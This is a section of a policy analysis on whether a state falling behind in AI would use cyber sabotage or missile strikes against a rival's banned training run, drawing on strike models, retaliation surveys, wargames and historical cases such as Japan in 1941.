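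## What cyber sabotage and military threats would achieve and provoke

Export bans rarely do much damage within 30 days, so a lagging state determined to stop the banned run before day 90 would have to consider hacking or missiles. Its decision would depend on how long an attack could delay the run and how violently the leading state would retaliate. No state is known to have attacked a rival's training run to enforce an agreement. The evidence on delay comes mainly from a computer model, and the evidence on retaliation from surveys, wargames and past confrontations between unequal powers.

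### How long strikes would delay a rival

The 2026 model of military strikes on data centres, cited earlier for its estimate of China's compute, measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of operations a country can perform multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Better methods therefore count the same way as more chips. The model projects when the United States and China would each have enough effective compute to build a very advanced AI, such as one that could take over AI research. It then repeats the projection with some of a country's compute removed, and the difference between the two dates is the delay caused by that loss.

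| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Chip production | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less once the defender has installed most of the chips it needs |
| Both together | Not much more peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

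Across all the scenarios, the delay was very roughly one to five years. It never exceeded three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

One large strike achieves little because countries are adding compute so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock is growing 2.5 times a year, about as fast as world chip sales. Without a strike, it would have 250 units in a year. If a strike destroys 90 of the 100 but construction continues as planned, the country has 160 units after a year and reaches 250 only four months late.

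A government can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, it gives the leading AI company 90% of that compute and of all the compute it builds later, and the company uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on existing compute and chip production. After a weaker attack, the company could end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

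The same thing could happen on day 60. In the 9-to-1 example, the leading state is using three of its nine units on the banned run, which needs another 90 unit-days of work. Suppose a strike destroys all three. If the government takes two weeks to move a saved copy to the other six units and then uses all six only for the run, it finishes on day 89, a day ahead of schedule. If it uses only three of the six, it finishes two weeks late. To delay the run until day 330, when the lagging state could match it, an attacker would have to destroy about 96% of the leading state's compute and prevent any replacement.

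By the model's estimates, a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, and a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. It would also damage the supply of foreign chips its own AI industry depends on. If the United States then struck back in proportion, China would end up further behind than before. Mazarr counts hundreds of targets and is even more pessimistic about whether an attack is feasible.

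Some of the model's assumptions probably make the delay look too short. It assumes the defender keeps building data centres on schedule, but private investors and insurers might refuse to back new ones after an attack. The model also covers only the destruction of compute, not hacking.

A delay could still be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate. But an attack would strengthen the leading state's belief that it needs powerful AI to protect itself. That state might disperse its projects among fortified sites under military control, where inspectors would find it much harder to check compliance with any later agreement.

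*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The sites went offline, disrupting banking and payments. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put full recovery at nearly half a year. Repairs can therefore take much longer than a 90-day run, though a developer with spare compute elsewhere wouldn't have to wait for them.

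The Iranian case provides little evidence about whether such a strike would start a war. The United States had already been bombing Iran since February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Iran also hit sites in neighbouring Gulf states, not in the United States.

### What a threat of force could do

A threat to delay a training run by two weeks is not very frightening in itself. A threat of missile strikes, which the UN Charter forbids, would get most of its power from the danger that the first strike would lead to a war neither government could control. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as a threat that leaves something to chance. A state can make such a threat without being able to win the war and without any training compute.

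In the earlier deterrence example, the leading state came out 4 ahead by cheating. If it would lose 100 on the same scale in a war, a confrontation with a 4% risk of war would cancel that advantage.

The lagging state must accept the same risk. If it would also lose 100 in a war, a 4% risk of war is an expected loss of 4, while tolerating the breach means losing 10. The confrontation is therefore worthwhile for the lagging state only if it has at least a 40% chance of making its rival comply. If the leading state has already decided to finish the run, the lagging state takes on the risk and gains nothing.

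The leading state can make threats too, by promising severe retaliation for any attack. Each government then has a reason to look more willing to risk war than the other, and a misread bluff could start a war that neither wants.

### What cyber sabotage could add

Cyber sabotage might slow the banned run without killing anyone, but one successful attack would rarely be enough. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran soon replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A training run could recover faster, because developers can go back to a saved copy.

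Hackers also tend to lose their way in once they use it, because the victim investigates, repairs the weakness and watches more closely for the next attempt. After a few serious attacks, the victim might disconnect its most sensitive systems from outside networks and screen its staff more carefully. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks adds that even demonstrating a cyber capability can make a threat less credible, since it prompts the other side to fix the weakness. A government can display a missile without this drawback.

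This weakens sabotage as a deterrent. In the earlier example, a two-in-three chance of ruining the run was just enough to discourage a breach. Suppose the leading state keeps resuming from a saved copy, so the lagging state has to succeed three times, with a two-in-three chance each time. The chance of ruining the run falls to only 30%. The leading state's expected gain is then 4.2, well above the 2 it would lose through in-kind retaliation, so it goes ahead with the breach. Each attempt would need an 87% chance of success to restore the original odds, and later attempts would probably be harder.

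Sabotage may be more useful for gaining time. If each success delays the leading state's run by two weeks, the lagging state would need about 17 successes to hold the run back until day 330, when it could match it. Two successes would move the finish from day 90 to day 118. The quickest trade disputes in the previous section produced a first deal after 21 to 38 days, so a penalty announced on day 60 might bring a deal by day 98. Limited sabotage could therefore give economic pressure a chance to work, provided it didn't make the leading state too angry to bargain.

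Delaney suggests that sabotage could matter even if it caused no delay. China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust the model with sensitive military work. Engineers could investigate, but it is difficult to prove that a very large model contains nothing harmful. Such distrust would ease China's fears about weapons more than its fears about AI research, since a laboratory could use a model it did not fully trust and check the results.

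Strong defences against hackers could also lead a frightened lagging state to turn to missiles sooner, if they left cyber sabotage no chance of working. Delaney notes that people who want the threat of sabotage to restrain AI development might therefore prefer data centres without the very highest level of cyber protection. But this weakness would also make the model easier to steal, and other governments or criminals could exploit the same weakness.

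### How people respond to cyber and physical attacks

Surveys suggest that people want less violent retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that does the same harm. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with almost 1,100 Americans and described the results on the political science website Good Authority. Each respondent read about an attack on important American infrastructure. The researchers varied the type of attack (cyberattack, airstrike or nuclear attack) and the amount of damage.

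If a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents would support airstrikes in return. Support rose to 55% if the attack was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider also concluded that Americans would regard a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive. That makes the 2018 American hint of such a response, which worried Wildeford and Delaney, somewhat less believable. Still, 42% is a large minority, and a president can order an attack without majority support.

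Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. Sabotage that only spoiled a training run should therefore provoke less public anger than an operation that cut off a hospital's electricity.

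*Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 paper by Kreps and Schneider for the finding that people generally retaliate less readily against cyberattacks, but argues that secrecy matters more than the type of attack, because the response depends mainly on how sure people are about who attacked them and how soon they find out. Secrecy would protect the lagging state less than it might hope. If China publicly accused the United States of a breach on day 60 and the data centre failed on day 65, Americans would readily suspect China. The rules on countermeasures would make the culprit even more obvious, because they require the wronged state to demand compliance first.

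Other experiments gave people more responses to choose from. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey of 800 people in which respondents chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time, and the result seemed to depend on the type of government involved. Jensen and Valeriano's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019) reviewed simulations and surveys and concluded that cyber operations usually offer a way out of a crisis without military force. For example, a leader under pressure to act can approve a cyber operation instead of an airstrike.

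*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis wargame with 580 players. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, and others both or neither. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that could hack the enemy were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces by other means. Vulnerable teams were sometimes tempted to let junior commanders or machines decide when to launch, which could increase the risk of an accident.

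These findings fit an American breach fairly well in one respect, since many of the people surveyed were American and the United States would be the victim of the sabotage. But none of them covers a victim that had broken an agreement first, which is the central feature of this case. Americans might think that their government had brought the attack on itself, or they might never accept that it had cheated.

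### Why a crisis could be different

Past cyber operations mostly took place when the countries involved were not close to war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that hacking relieves pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a nonlethal way to act on a grievance, but that in an acute crisis the same operation can look like the beginning of an attack. An article by Healey and Singh in War on the Rocks accepts the sceptics' explanations of why cyber conflict has not yet turned into conventional war, but lists factors that could amplify it.

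The breach on day 60 would be an acute crisis, especially if the lagging state was also threatening missile strikes. The leading state could not easily tell whether a failure at one data centre was the whole operation or preparation for a larger one. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns against relying on cyber operations to calm such a crisis, because nobody has seen them used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

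Cyber sabotage could also cause trouble before any breach. To act within 30 days, the lagging state would probably need to have hacked into the leading state's systems beforehand. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a government that discovers such an intruder might expect an imminent attack and strike first. It might also mistake ordinary spying for preparation to attack. Under a training limit, the lagging state has good reason to spy on its rival's data centres to check compliance, and the leading state could mistake this for planned sabotage.

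The danger is greatest when hackers reach systems connected with nuclear weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that a government might wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack, and feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider finds little evidence that cyber operations generally make crises more violent, but considers attacks that destroy trust in data especially dangerous, because leaders may no longer know what is happening. Sabotaging a commercial data centre would be less alarming than sabotaging one that also processed military warnings. A government could reduce this risk by keeping commercial computing and military warning systems in separate data centres.

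Missile strikes carry a more direct nuclear risk. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden 2021) examines how conventional strikes on a great power's home territory could lead to nuclear use. The risk depends largely on whether each side understands where the other draws the line between conventional and nuclear war. A training treaty could define which data centres count as civilian, but it could hardly settle how a president would interpret approaching missiles.

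### What AI exercises have recorded

Researchers have run several games about AI rivalry, but no published exercise seems to report both its design and how often the lagging side chose sabotage, force or restraint. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators oversaw across four years. It found AI races destabilising and cooperation important for avoiding disaster. The paper usefully summarises experienced observers' impressions, but it does not report how often lagging players escalated.

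RAND's exercises come closer to official decision-making. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised a simulated US National Security Advisor during a crisis over advanced AI. Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, as the theory of preventive war predicts. However, the players represented the United States, which currently has more compute.

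*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from RAND, gives a gloomier result. It formally models American and Chinese AI development as a game in which cooperation produces the most economic growth. If the countries play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability. But governments bound by a treaty are playing the repeated game described earlier, which gives them a reason for restraint unless one of them thinks the next few months will decide everything.

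### Japan's closing window in 1941

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 is an example of a weaker country choosing force because it expected to become much weaker. The United States had frozen Japanese assets that July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and its oil shipments to Japan soon stopped. Japan had been getting about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its stocks would last two years at most. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944.

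Japan's leaders knew the odds were poor. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned that he could promise success for only six months to a year. The leaders hoped to seize enough territory and oil to make the United States accept a compromise. They refused the peaceful alternative, which was to give up much of what Japan had conquered in China.

The 1922 Washington treaty also played a part. It had held Japan to three-fifths of American battleship tonnage, and Japan left the naval limits at the end of 1936. Many Japanese officers had seen the ratio as an insult, but the treaty had also restrained the United States, which could build far more ships. Once both countries were free to build, the United States pulled ahead.

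The crisis of 1941 also shows how economic pressure can shorten the time a weaker state thinks it has to act. If China answered a breach by withholding minerals and the United States responded with much tighter chip controls, China might conclude that its position would only get worse, which would strengthen the case for acting before day 90.

### Slower responses with a nuclear deterrent

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme aimed at stopping nuclear missiles in flight, which the Soviet Union could not easily match. Soviet scientists recommended an "asymmetric response" of cheaper measures, such as decoys and additional warheads, that would overwhelm a defence without copying it. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) shows that the Soviet government also approved large missile-defence and space programmes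 of its own, most of which came to nothing. It did not use force against the American programme.

The Soviet Union could wait because a working missile defence was many years away, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. A banned AI model might be ready in 30 days. China also has nuclear weapons, but its leaders would have much less time to find a cheap countermeasure.

Russia responded in a similar way when the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In March 2018 President Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences, including a manoeuvrable hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

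The United States withdrew lawfully under the treaty's exit clause, so it did not breach the treaty. The case still resembles a failed limit on AI training, because the stronger side escaped a restriction and the weaker side responded with a different technology. That response took 16 years to appear in full and led to no direct fighting, but it left both countries with weapons that arms-control agreements had not been written to cover.

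To offset India's larger conventional forces, Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war. Vipin Narang calls this asymmetric escalation in *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), and finds that it deters major conventional attacks better than a promise to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. It also requires Pakistan to have weapons ready for quick use, which makes theft, accidents and unauthorised launches harder to prevent.

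Pakistan's threat has not prevented all fighting. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists the conflict among recent ones in which operations can cross from land, sea and air into cyberspace, space and information, and warns that such operations can affect both conventional and nuclear forces.

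A state falling behind in AI could copy Pakistan's approach by putting more nuclear weapons on alert, or by announcing that it might use them in response to a wider range of attacks. This could make the leading state more cautious about using the finished model for military advantage, but it would not stop the banned training run. The risk of nuclear war would also remain higher long after the dispute over the run had ended.

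### Why wars alone give a misleading picture

T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) examines six wars that weaker powers began, including Japan's attack on the United States and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Paul found that weaker states were more likely to attack when they had limited aims, a temporary advantage in offensive weapons, support from a great power, or an unstable government. They could choose war without expecting total victory. Egypt, for example, wanted to cross the Suez Canal and force a political settlement.

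Three of the six wars involved an attack on the forces of a nuclear power: China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, Egypt fought Israel (which almost certainly had nuclear weapons), and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. So a stronger state's nuclear weapons do not guarantee that a weaker state will hold back. But all three wars were fought in disputed or distant territory, whereas a strike on an American data centre would hit the homeland.

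Ukraine has shown that even this barrier can fail during a war. In June 2025 its drones attacked long-range bombers deep inside Russia, some of which could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. But Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than three years, so it had much less to lose by escalating than China would on day 60.

Studying only wars makes sense for understanding how such wars begin, but it cannot show how often weaker states hold back in the same circumstances. Suppose there are 100 disputes between unequal powers, and in 30 of them the weaker side expects to lose ground quickly. Wars follow in five of those 30 and in one of the other 70. Expecting to lose ground quickly makes war about 12 times as likely, but 25 of the 30 states that expected it did not fight. Someone who studied only the six wars would find that expectation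 in five of them and might wrongly conclude that it almost always leads to war.

Cases of restraint are also easy to miss because governments may hide them. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, Syria did not acknowledge the attack. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) explains that Syria knew any effective response would risk unacceptable escalation. A government that secretly learned of an illegal training run might stay silent for the same reason, and the case would never appear in a database of international crises.

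### When force becomes more likely

The table compares the historical cases on the conditions that seem most relevant to an AI breach.

| State | Expected loss of ground | Alternative to force | Secure nuclear deterrent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Within two years | None its leaders would accept | No | War |
| Soviet Union, from 1983 | Over decades | Countermeasures | Yes | New weapons and research |
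| Russia, from 2002 | Over decades | New missiles | Yes | Exit from START II and new weapons |
| Pakistan, from 1998 | Gradual | Threat of early nuclear use | Probably | Greater reliance on nuclear weapons |

The pattern fits the theory of preventive war, but it can't show which condition matters most, because Japan was worse placed than the other states on all three. It was short of time and had neither an acceptable alternative nor a nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949 comes closer to separating the conditions. It faced an American nuclear monopoly, but it had spies in the American bomb project and scientists able to use the stolen information. It tested its own bomb in August 1949 without having gone to war over the American lead.

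That case supports the argument, which Karl Mueller and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) both make about AI, that a lagging state can copy the leader's technology instead of using force. If the leading state secured its models perfectly against copying, it would protect its lead but give the lagging state one less reason to wait.

On day 60, China would have a nuclear deterrent and some prospect of copying the model. Its leaders might still think they had little time if they expected the finished AI to start improving itself quickly or to threaten their nuclear forces. They could then see themselves in Japan's position, even if American officials thought the comparison absurd. If they expected only a modest lead, the slower Soviet and Russian responses would be a better guide to how China would act.

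### Experiments worth running

Existing experiments don't test how people respond to an attack when their own country had first broken a training limit. Survey researchers could test this by telling half of the respondents that it had, and varying whether the attack was cyber sabotage or a missile strike. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 for the four versions. They would need respondents in both the United States and China, and ideally some former officials, since the public does not decide how to respond.

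A wargame could test separately the conditions that occur together in historical cases. Some teams playing the lagging state would have 30 days to act and others several years. Researchers could also vary whether theft was possible and whether the team trusted its nuclear deterrent, which makes eight versions of the game. With 580 players in teams of five, each version would have about 14 or 15 teams, enough to reveal large differences but not small ones. Publishing each team's first move and its rival's reply would fill the main gap in current AI exercises.

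Companies could practise recovering from the sudden loss of a data centre, which would provide better evidence of how long sabotage would delay a training run. If a developer could resume a large run elsewhere within a few days, one successful strike or cyber operation would achieve very little. If moving took months, the two-week estimate in the day-60 example would be far too low. A government might want to advertise a short recovery time but keep a long one secret, since a long one would show its rivals that sabotage works.

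Historians could correct for the bias in studying only wars by also examining disputes that ended peacefully. The International Crisis Behavior project has records of nearly 500 crises since 1918. Researchers could pick out those between unequal powers and, without knowing how each one ended, code whether the weaker side expected to lose ground quickly. It would be hard to find out what leaders believed at the time, because officials who went to war have an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had run out of alternatives.
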